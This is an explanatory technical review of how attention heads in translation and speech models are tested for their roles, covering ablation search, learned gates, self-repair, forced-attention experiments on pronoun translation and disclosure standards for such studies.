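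Sequential backward selection is a greedy method that tests the removal of each head, removes the one whose removal does the least harm, and then repeats the test on the remaining heads. With 48 heads this takes 48 + 47 + … + 1 = 1,176 runs. In the example, removing one "bat" head does 0.05 of harm. Removing the other would then do a further 0.64, so the method removes the unrelated head instead. Which of the two "bat" heads goes first is close to arbitrary, so an early removal means only that the model could do without that head while the others were present.

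The search evaluates only the next removal. Once the decoder has lost "hört", removing the head that reads "auf" causes a further loss of only 0.22, but the search can reach that step only by first accepting a loss of 2.08. It would also keep two heads that cancel each other out if removing either one alone did harm, even if removing both did none.

Learned gates replace the search with training. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* multiplies each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and adds a penalty for open gates to the translation loss:

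$$\mathcal{L} + c\sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of open gates, because that number changes in jumps. During training, each gate is instead a random number between 0 and 1 that has a substantial chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and the penalty applies to the probability that it isn't 0. In practice, nearly all gates end up fully open or fully closed, and a larger $c$ closes more of them.

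Most of that study concerns the encoder, where the method removed 38 of 48 self-attention heads from an English-Russian model and BLEU fell by 0.15. When the gates covered all attention types, the model kept 30 of 48 cross-attention heads, 14 encoder self-attention heads and 31 decoder self-attention heads, and scored 29.62 BLEU against 29.6 for the full model. With only 12 cross-attention heads and fewer of each other type, it scored 28.90.

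However, the weights keep training while the gates close, so the surviving heads can take over functions from the removed ones. This happened in the encoder, where some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Learned gates therefore show how few heads a retrained model needs, but they are weaker evidence about which heads the original model used. Freezing all the other weights and training only the gates would avoid this problem.

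### A translation model with five source languages

Kim and colleagues compared ranking with backward selection in a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. The model has six encoder layers and three decoder layers, with 16 cross-attention heads in each decoder layer, or 48 in total. They chose heads on 1,771 sentences from TED talks and tested the choice on another 2,137, without retraining the model. Each sentence was available in all five source languages with the same English reference, so BLEU scores are comparable across languages.

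Backward selection on the cross-attention heads required translating about 2.1 million sentences for each language. For the encoder's 96 heads, Kim and colleagues say it takes almost 96² (9,216) translations of the whole development set, but the algorithm as printed requires only about half as many, 4,656.

The model could lose about 30% of its heads of either attention type with little drop in BLEU, which is about 14 of 48 heads in cross-attention. These figures are approximate because they come from curves smoothed by regression. Among the rankings that need little compute, confidence worked best for the encoder and coverage for cross-attention. Both beat a random order, and backward selection beat both. Kim and colleagues call backward selection exhaustive, but it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible groups, so a better choice of 14 heads may exist.

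The important heads were mostly the same for all five languages. One exception was head 7 in layer 2 of the decoder's cross-attention, which backward selection ranked least important for Korean but quite important for the other four. Removing it alone raised Korean-English BLEU by 0.03 and lowered the scores of other pairs by up to 0.5.

The Korean result may mean that the decoder needs nothing from this head when the source is Korean, or that other heads carry the same information. Removing the head together with each of the other 47 heads, on Korean sentences only, would help show which explanation is right. The BLEU differences also need a significance test, which Kim and colleagues don't report. The test is particularly important because they picked out this head for how much its rank varied.

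Rankings made for one language did not work significantly better than a shared ranking. For cross-attention, the smallest p-value was 0.40. This is weak evidence that the languages use the same heads, because the Mann-Whitney test treats the BLEU scores along each removal curve as an unordered sample. BLEU falls so far along every curve that a small but consistent gap between two curves would be hard to detect.

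### Do deep heads divide up the word orders?

Zhang and colleagues applied learned gates to the attention heads of a model that translates between English and German, French and Romanian. After fine-tuning the model for each direction, they closed the gates on roughly two-thirds of its 144 heads, which lowered BLEU by an average of 0.28. Forty-five heads stayed open in all six directions.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the heads cooperate from a different measurement. For each content word the model was about to write, they checked whether a cross-attention head attended most to the aligned source word. Fine-tuning improved translation but lowered the best head's accuracy in four of the six directions and left it unchanged in the other two. However, the share of words for which at least one head in the fourth layer was right rose in five of the six directions, for example from 94.3% to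 95.2% for English to Romanian. They infer that different heads cover different possible word orders.

The changes are small, with most of the increases for the whole layer between 0.1 and 0.3 points. The paper doesn't check whether the heads fail on the same words, but its accuracies can be used to test this. In the fine-tuned German-English model, five heads in that layer are right for 78%, 78%, 66%, 67% and 82% of words. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss together on only 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.34 × 0.33 × 0.18 ≈ 0.1% of words. The whole layer, which has three more heads, misses 3.2%. The heads therefore tend to fail on the same words, whereas heads that covered different options should fail on different words. Some words may be hard for every head, which could hide a division of labour on the rest.

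Ablation would test more directly whether heads divide up the possible continuations of a translation. At a step with two possible continuations, one head may attend to the source word for the first and another head to the source word for the second. If the heads are dividing them up, removing either head should shift probability towards the other head's continuation.

### Direct and total effects

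Redundant heads do the same work in the intact model, whereas compensation occurs when later components change their contribution after an ablation. Measuring compensation requires a head's direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit of the next word (the word's score before the softmax), with all other components fixed at their original values. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the head and lets later components respond.

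Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components made up for 60% of the head's direct contribution.

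The direct effect is easy to compute if the final normalization factor stays fixed, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. In the original Transformer layout, which normalizes after every addition, the experimenter has to fix all the later factors too. The measure is also of little use for early heads, which can be essential but have almost no direct effect because they work mainly by supplying information to later layers.

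### The Hydra effect and what followed

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

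Heads in this model compensate for removed ones even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. So the earlier hypothesis that models learn to compensate because of dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the effect varied widely from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the ablated head's original contribution. They identified two mechanisms and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

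One is normalization. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalization step divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the original logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so normalization alone hides nearly half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head they examined, the ratio was above 1 for all of the selected words under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. Zeroing a head may therefore make it look less important than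 it is.

The other mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, involves neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is therefore 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

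### Compensation as a fixed response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. On this account, later components always respond to a signal in the same fixed proportion, and ablation changes how much of it they receive rather than switching them on.

To test this, they vary the signal in steps. Let $a$ be a component's activation on one input and $a'$ its activation on a matched input with the opposite answer. With $m$ as the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$, any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose

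$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation from the opposite input, and 0 is the midpoint between them. For example, the invented head from the discussion of replacement values had an output of 3.4 on one sentence and 1.0 on another, and we can treat the two sentences as a matched pair.

| Replacement | Dose when the original output is 3.4 | Dose when the original output is 1.0 |
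|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.83 | +1.83 |
| Mean (2.2) | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted constant (2.8) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output on the other sentence | −1 | −1 |

Zeroing does opposite things to the two sentences. It pushes the 3.4 past the other sentence's value but makes the 1.0 even more distinctive than it was. An experimenter who zeroes the head on many sentences is averaging over doses that nobody chose. This could make self-repair look noisy even if every later component followed a simple rule. (A real head's output is a vector, so the dose of a zero or a constant makes sense only along one chosen direction.)

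Ahmad and colleagues worked with four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different doses and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$, mostly single neurons and single directions in the output of attention heads. They did this by swapping the unit's activation for its value on the opposite statement and recording how far the verdict weakened. Between doses of −1 and +1, they propose a straight line:

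$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a "counterweight", and one with a positive slope is a "relay". For one Mistral neuron, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.40. Its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and about 0 when the signal is reversed. These values all lie on the same line, but to someone who compared only the intact and reversed values, the neuron would appear to compensate for the reversal.

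Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at ±0.5, depending on the model. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the weights of the two units were aligned, which suggests that the coupling exists before any ablation.

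Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. Two heads that copy the name supplied the signal. Of ten heads in later layers, seven followed the rule, all with negative slopes, and earlier research had labelled five of those seven as backups. One of the other three had a curved response. It received much of the signal through a second head, and its response became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled that head.

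This is good evidence against components that lie idle until a signal disappears, since their responses should stay flat and then jump. But the response may not be exactly linear. A curve through the same three doses predicted the responses at the held-out doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, and most responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

"Counterweight" is also a misleading name for some of the units. One direction in a Mistral head has an $\text{own}_r$ of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It supports the verdict at every dose from +1 to −1 and contributes more as the main signal weakens, as a backup would. So we can't tell from a negative slope alone whether a unit opposes the verdict or supports it to varying degrees.

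Normalization still matters for deletions despite the rule, as Ahmad and colleagues accept. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but their method replaces a signal with its opposite, which may not shrink the residual stream the way a deletion does. The claim that self-repair has one explanation is therefore too strong for the zero and mean ablations that most head studies use.

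### Looking for compensation in cross-attention

This evidence on self-repair comes from decoder-only models, so the percentages may not carry over to cross-attention. Unlike a decoder-only model, an encoder-decoder lets every decoder layer read the encoder's output again. If a head in layer 2 no longer supplies "bat", a head in layer 5 can still get it from the source. Heads in the same layer can't compensate for each other because they don't receive each other's output. The last layer has no later heads to compensate for it, which would fit the heavy losses that Michel and colleagues found there.

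Different kinds of compensation can produce a positive interaction between an early head and a later component. In the anti-erasure example, removing the head lowers the right word's score by 0.3, removing the neuron raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. Counting drops as positive, the interaction is 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = +0.7, the same sign as for two heads that both read "bat". Removing only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because this makes the right word more likely if the component cancels the head's output but changes little if it is a spare reader of "bat".

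Another test for compensation is to repeat the ablation with the attention weights of later heads frozen. If removing the early head now does much more harm, the later heads had been compensating by attending to different source tokens. If the harm stays the same, any compensation comes from elsewhere, such as normalization or the feed-forward layers.

An experimenter can also adapt the dose method to the pronoun example by recording the early head's output for "bat" and for a noun that is masculine in German, feeding the decoder mixtures of the two outputs, and tracking how much each later cross-attention head favours "sie" over "er". A contribution that changes steadily from the first step suggests a standing response, while one that stays flat until most of the gender information is gone and then rises would suggest a true backup.

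## Deciding what role a head may be said to have

Calling a cross-attention head a "pronoun head" or an "alignment head" can mean several things, and some need much more evidence than others. The table lists four common claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head attends to certain source tokens | More weight on the labelled tokens, just before the decoder writes the word, than a guess from position would give |
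| The output depends on the head | A larger loss from ablating it than from ablating matched random heads, with a fair replacement value |
| The output depends on the head's attention to those tokens | A loss when only those tokens lose attention, mostly on words that need them |
| The head does this across inputs and tasks | The same result on new sentences, on other tasks and in free generation, for a head chosen beforehand |

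*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* calls a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. This definition is clear and easy to check, but it describes only where the head attends.

An output can also depend on a head that attends somewhere else. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied decoder-only models that change their answer when the prompt hints at one. Some important heads, called readers, attended mostly to the hinted letter. Others, called writers, attended mostly elsewhere, but replacing their output with their output from a prompt without the hint tended to restore the original answer. A cross-attention head could also work like a writer, because its query comes from the decoder and reflects what earlier heads have supplied.

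Showing that the output depends on attention to particular tokens also requires a comparison with other tokens. Suppose a head gives "bat" and "hair" 0.3 of its attention each. If reducing the attention on "bat" to 0.01 lowers pronoun accuracy by 4 points, and doing the same for "hair" lowers it by 3.5, most of the 4-point loss probably comes from disturbing the head rather than from losing attention to "bat" in particular.

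### Six kinds of head in pronoun translation

Mąka and colleagues tested attention and dependence separately in two encoder-decoder translation models. OPUS-MT, which translates English into German, has six decoder layers with eight cross-attention heads each. The 600-million-parameter version of the multilingual NLLB-200 has 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each. They fine-tuned both models to use earlier sentences as context and scored them on the 12,000 English-German pronoun examples from Müller and colleagues. They also tested NLLB-200 on 14,000 similar English-French examples.

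When the decoder generates the German pronoun, a cross-attention head can attend to the English pronoun or to the noun it refers to. A decoder self-attention head can attend to the German noun, if the prefix contains it. Mąka and colleagues measured each head's attention to these tokens, then set it to 0.01 or 0.99 and recorded the change in accuracy. They sorted the heads into six broad categories.

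| Category | Attends already | Share of 0.01 | Share of 0.99 | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | no | no effect | no effect | Plays no part in this task |
| Attending, fully responsive | yes | loss | gain | The model uses it and could use it more |
| Attending, negatively responsive | yes | loss | no gain | Already helps as much as it can |
| Attending, positively responsive | yes | no loss | gain | Attends too weakly in some examples, and other heads cover the rest |
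| Attending, non-responsive | yes | no loss | no gain | Serves some other task |
| Non-attending, positively responsive | no | no loss | gain | Could help, but the model doesn't use it |

A head can be in different categories for different tokens. Losses at 0.99 don't affect the category, because forcing attention onto one token takes it away from others the head may need. Gains at 0.01 don't affect it either, although such a gain might mean that the token was misleading the decoder.

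Average attention can also hide some heads. A head that gives the noun half its attention in one example out of ten, and almost none in the rest, averages about 0.05. It would look non-attending, yet a share of 0.01 could do harm in the examples where it does attend. Such a head fits none of the six categories.

In OPUS-MT, six cross-attention heads stood out for attending to the English pronoun, but only heads 1 and 2 of layer 5 responded, and head 2 responded less than head 1. No cross-attention head gave much attention to the English noun, but forcing head 8 of layer 5 to attend to it raised accuracy. In NLLB-200, the cross-attention heads that attended most to the English pronoun responded little or not at all.

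The strongest effects were in decoder self-attention. Head 4 in the last layer of OPUS-MT attends to the German noun. Setting the share of its attention on that noun to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5.

This makes sense linguistically, because the pronoun has to agree with the German noun used in the translation. "Car" can become "der Wagen", which is masculine, or "das Auto", which is neuter, so the English noun alone doesn't determine the pronoun. But the test also favours self-attention by supplying a correct German translation of the earlier sentences. In real use, the model would have to use its own translation, which may contain mistakes.

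Small responses need to be interpreted carefully. The version of OPUS-MT without context could be tested only on the 2,400 German examples that have the noun in the same sentence as the pronoun. At its accuracy of 81.46%, the 99% confidence interval is about ±2 points. Comparing the two runs example by example would be more precise, but a gain of 1 or 2 points for one of many heads could still be due to chance.

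### Could do and does

A gain at 0.99 shows that a head can pass on useful information, but not that it does so in the intact model. The experimenter has specified which noun matters, much as an oracle mask specifies which words matter for a summarization head. Head 8 of layer 5 is the clearest case, since it helps when forced to attend to the English noun but normally gives it little attention. We can fairly say that this head could supply information about the noun, but not that it selects the noun.

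Training a head to attend to the right token is a harder test, because the head must then find the token on its own. Mąka and colleagues trained only the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, using 8,347 examples from another collection. The table shows gains in percentage points for two heads of OPUS-MT.

| Earlier sentences used | Intact accuracy | Cross-attention head, forced | Cross-attention head, tuned | Self-attention head, forced | Self-attention head, tuned |
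|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 2.75 | 2.29 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Up to one | 78.35% | 2.43 | 2.33 | 5.18 | 3.73 |
| Up to three | 79.08% | 2.56 | 2.15 | 7.20 | 2.96 |

The cross-attention head, head 1 of layer 5, was tuned to attend to the English pronoun. The self-attention head, head 4 of layer 6, was tuned to attend to the German noun. Tuning it produced the largest gain, nearly 5 points. BLEU on ordinary text hardly changed.

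The self-attention head kept less of its forced gain as the context grew. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few distant nouns, or that the head's input lacked the information it needed to find them. The results for the cross-attention head fit both explanations. Its tuned gain stayed above 2 points at every context size, and the pronoun it has to find is always in the current sentence.

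They also forced pairs of responsive heads together and measured how much the gains overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{(g_A + g_B) - g_{AB}}{g_A + g_B}$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the separate gains and $g_{AB}$ is the joint gain. If the separate gains are 3 and 2 points and the joint gain is 4.2, the overlap is 16%. The overlap was below 30% for every pair and mostly below 20% for German, so Mąka and colleagues conclude that the heads are not very redundant. However, this measures overlap in the heads' possible contributions, and each head in the intact model could still compensate for the loss of the other. Testing this would require lowering both heads' shares to 0.01.

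### Later work by the same group

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four decoder-only models. They now separate three meanings of a head's function. The head may attend to a token, its attention may be necessary (accuracy falls at 0.01), or more attention may be beneficial (accuracy rises at 0.99). They concentrate on the last because it can guide fine-tuning.

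Testing every combination of head and token pair on one dataset would have taken 5,824 GPU hours for their largest model. They used gradients with respect to the attention weights to pick the most promising 3% of combinations and forced the attention shares only for those, which cut the time to 175 hours. This shortlist favours heads that could help, and is less suited to finding heads the model already depends on, because increasing a necessary head's attention may not improve the result.

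Many heads attended strongly to a relevant token, but setting their share of attention on it to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. These heads may already have been contributing as much as they could, in which case accuracy should fall when the share drops below its usual level. Mąka and colleagues tried shares from 0.01 to 0.99 for two such heads, and accuracy stayed within the confidence interval of the intact model. They suggest that other heads attending to the same tokens make up for any loss. The 2024 study interpreted this kind of result as a sign that the head serves another task. Lowering the shares of two such heads together would help decide between these explanations.

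Tuning also recovered the gain from forcing less reliably than before. One head gained 2.84 points when forced and 2.72 when tuned, but another gained 3.58 when forced and 1.00 when tuned.

### A position is not a token

The cross-attention head that responds to the English pronoun is puzzling because that pronoun is always "it" in the German test, and "it" alone doesn't determine whether the decoder should write "er", "sie" or "es".

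One explanation is context mixing, in which the encoder has already copied information about the noun to the position of "it". Another is that the head only signals that a pronoun is due, which lets self-attention in the last layer attend to the German noun. The forced share doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because more attention to "it" should help under either one. Under the first, the head mainly supplies information about the noun, so calling it a pronoun selector would be misleading.

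Speech models have the same problem, since a cross-attention weight points to a position in the encoder's output and not directly to a stretch of sound. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, by Papi, Fucci and colleagues, measures how well the weights match what the model uses. It tests three models that transcribe English speech, two of which also handle Italian and translate between the two languages.

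For the input, they divided each spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy over time and frequency, into small regions. They blanked each region with a probability of 0.5, repeated this 20,000 times, and recorded how much the model's predictions for each output token changed. Regions whose removal changed the predictions more got higher scores, and the scores form a saliency map. For the encoder's output, they set each vector to zero with a probability of 0.7 and scored the positions in the same way.

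They then correlated the maps with the attention weights. With attention averaged over heads and layers, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.63 for the input and 0.52 to 0.75 for the encoder's output, depending on the model, language and task. They concluded that cross-attention accounts for about 50% of input relevance and at best 52–75% of encoder-output saliency.

These percentages are correlation coefficients treated as shares. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5, 27% for 0.52 and 56% for 0.75. "Half an explanation" therefore overstates how much the input explains.

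Papi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets of correlations to context mixing. That is plausible, but the input maps also lost detail when they were compressed to match the attention weights, which have no frequency axis. The researchers tested each map by removing the regions it ranked highest and measuring how much the transcript got worse. The full map scored 91.3, the compressed map 52.9 and attention 41.2. Some of the lower correlation with the input may therefore come from compression.

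Attention and saliency disagreed even without interference from context mixing. But the weak correlations between single heads and the input map, from −0.02 to 0.52 in the English-only model, aren't strong evidence against a specialized role. The map covers everything the model uses, so a head that reliably attends to one kind of sound would match it poorly.

Other studies differ on how much context a speech encoder adds. Glazer and colleagues played Whisper synthetic sentences in which the spoken word was less likely than a similar-sounding one, such as "white lice" where a listener expects "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of 700 cases. Replacing parts of the encoder's activity with activity recorded on white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those, so the encoder seems to favour words that fit the context. By contrast, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone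 Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, found that encoder-decoder speech models relate words to their context mostly in the decoder. Experimenters therefore need to check how much context the encoder adds in the model they are studying.

### Changing the source word itself

The most direct check is to change the source word before the encoder reads it, for example from "bat" to "comb", whose German translation, "Kamm", is masculine. The two nouns should have the same number of tokens so the positions line up. The German prefix must not contain the noun, or the decoder could get the gender from it.

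The experimenter runs the encoder on both versions and gives the decoder a mixture of the two outputs. The log-odds of "sie" over "er" might then be as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Encoder output given to the decoder | Log-odds of "sie" over "er" |
|---|---|
| Everything from the "bat" version | +2.0 |
| Everything from the "comb" version | −2.0 |
| Only the noun's position from the "comb" version | +1.2 |
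| Only the position of "it" from the "comb" version | −0.4 |

Changing the whole source moves the log-odds by 4.0. Changing only the noun's position moves them by 0.8, and changing only the position of "it" moves them by 2.4. Most of the information about the noun would then be at "it", so an experiment that masked the noun's position would miss that information.

To test one head, the experimenter gives that head the encoder output from the edited version and gives every other head the original output. *HydraHead* (2026) calls this "path patching". Changing only the head's values, with its attention weights fixed, tests what it passes on from the positions it normally attends to. Changing its keys as well, and letting the weights change with them, tests whether the edit also moves its attention.

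If changing one head's input this way turns "sie" into "er", the head carries information that can determine the pronoun, though it may still need the rest of the model to do so. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that patching in general shows the effect of a replacement within the full model, which doesn't prove that the selected heads are enough on their own.

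### Heads with several functions

A head can pass all these tests for pronouns and still do other things. Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function it serves.

Most of the evidence that one head can perform several tasks comes from language models without cross-attention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split head outputs in GPT-2 small into simpler features and looked at the ten main features of each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so the study estimates that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. The estimate depends on what counts as a separate task, since two features that look unrelated may belong to one broader function. But an ablation confirmed the result for one head, which had the largest effect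 of any head in its layer on two different tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes another clear case, a head that helps continue ordered lists, such as the days of the week, and form acronyms.

A head's label can depend on which role is tested first. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested each role separately in BERT and found that, depending on the task, 42.1% to 88.8% of heads with a grammatical role also had a local one, attending to nearby words. A study that tested these heads for only one of the two roles would have labeled them with that role alone.

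Attending to a word does not always make that word more likely. In their 2026 study, Mąka and colleagues also used the task from Li and Janson's tests, in which a sentence about Mary and John should end with "John". Forcing one head to attend to the wrong name produced the largest improvement, raising the model's preference for the right name by more than 57%. The head may lower the probability of whatever name it attends to. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found that 20% to 36% of the heads it could classify seem to suppress words in this way. A description of a head's role should therefore include whether it makes the words it attends to more or less likely.

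The 2026 study also found "general-purpose" heads that improved several kinds of translation when forced to attend to different tokens. Calling one of them a pronoun head because the first test used pronouns would be misleading. "This head contributes to pronoun choice" is safer because it does not rule out other functions.

### Labels that hold in only one setting

The role assigned to a head may also depend on the test data. Kim and colleagues found a translation head that seemed unimportant for Korean but useful for four other source languages. In Michel and colleagues' model, the effects of removing heads agreed only moderately between news and Reddit comments. A role can also be harder to detect when the intact model already scores well. NLLB-200 with context chose the right French pronoun in almost 92% of examples, so there were fewer errors to correct by forcing a head than in German.

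Even within translation, success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. In *You Are What You Train*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned translation models on extra examples of one context-dependent problem at a time. In a decoder-only model, extra English-German examples of gendered pronouns raised accuracy on such pronouns by 7.6 points, but on formal and informal address by only 0.6. OPUS-MT and NLLB-200 also showed little or no transfer between problems. The experiment did not test individual heads, but it is a reason not to generalize from a result on pronouns to context as a whole.

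Fine-tuning can also change a head's role, so a role applies to a particular set of weights rather than to a model family. One encoder head in OPUS-MT attended from the English pronoun to its noun in every version of the model, but forcing that attention to 0.99 helped only in the version trained with three earlier sentences.

Mąka and colleagues scored prepared translations, but a model doesn't always generate the version it ranks highest. Counting correct pronouns in the tuned models' own translations would help show whether the gains carry over to decoding.

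### Why a limited claim can still be useful

One could reply to these cautions that a claim about a head's role can be useful without being complete. If a head's response to a forced share predicts that tuning it will correct errors, engineers can use that result without knowing what else the head does. The pronoun experiments support this, since the gains from forcing attention correctly identified heads worth tuning. A head's normal attention can also help predict errors. For head 4 in the last layer of OPUS-MT, attention to the German noun correlated with choosing the right pronoun at above 0.3. That is too weak to flag individual mistakes reliably, but it could help find sentences worth checking.

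Speech recognition has similar examples. Intervening on a single cross-attention head stopped many of Whisper's repetition loops. To reduce the text invented from noise, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three sets of self-attention heads instead of switching them off. According to *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), the share of noise clips that produced text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while the word error rate changed by only 0.07 points. Fine-tuning was a better repair than masking the heads, which had clearly harmed ordinary transcription.

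However, as the other fixes for this fault suggested, a successful repair doesn't establish where the problem began. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, fine-tuned different parts of Whisper small to stop it from producing text for recordings without speech. Training three selected heads stopped all such output in their tests. Training 95,232 randomly chosen parameters did too, though it took more steps, and it left the word error rate at 5.2%, close to the original 5.11%. The random set was matched in size to another method, not to the three heads, so this isn't an exact control, but it still shows that training can fix this fault from many places in the model.

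The pronoun study needs the same control. Tuning randomly chosen heads on the same 8,347 examples would show how much of the gain depends on which heads are tuned. If tuning the selected heads produces a clearly larger gain, their forced responses were a useful guide to where to repair the model. Finding out what the intact model uses those heads for would still require lowering their attention.

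### What to disclose

A report on a head's role should state:

- which claim it makes, for which model weights, layer, head and type of attention
- how the source tokens were labelled, and whether the same sentences served to choose the head and to test it
- what the experiment changed, at which output steps, and what replaced the original values
- whether scoring used fixed prefixes, contrastive pairs or free generation, and where any target-language context came from
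- the intact score, the uncertainty, the number of heads and token pairs tested, and the results for all of them
- what happened to matched random heads and to words that don't depend on the source
- whether changing the source word itself changed what the head passed on
- which other datasets, languages and functions the authors tested, including those where the role did not hold
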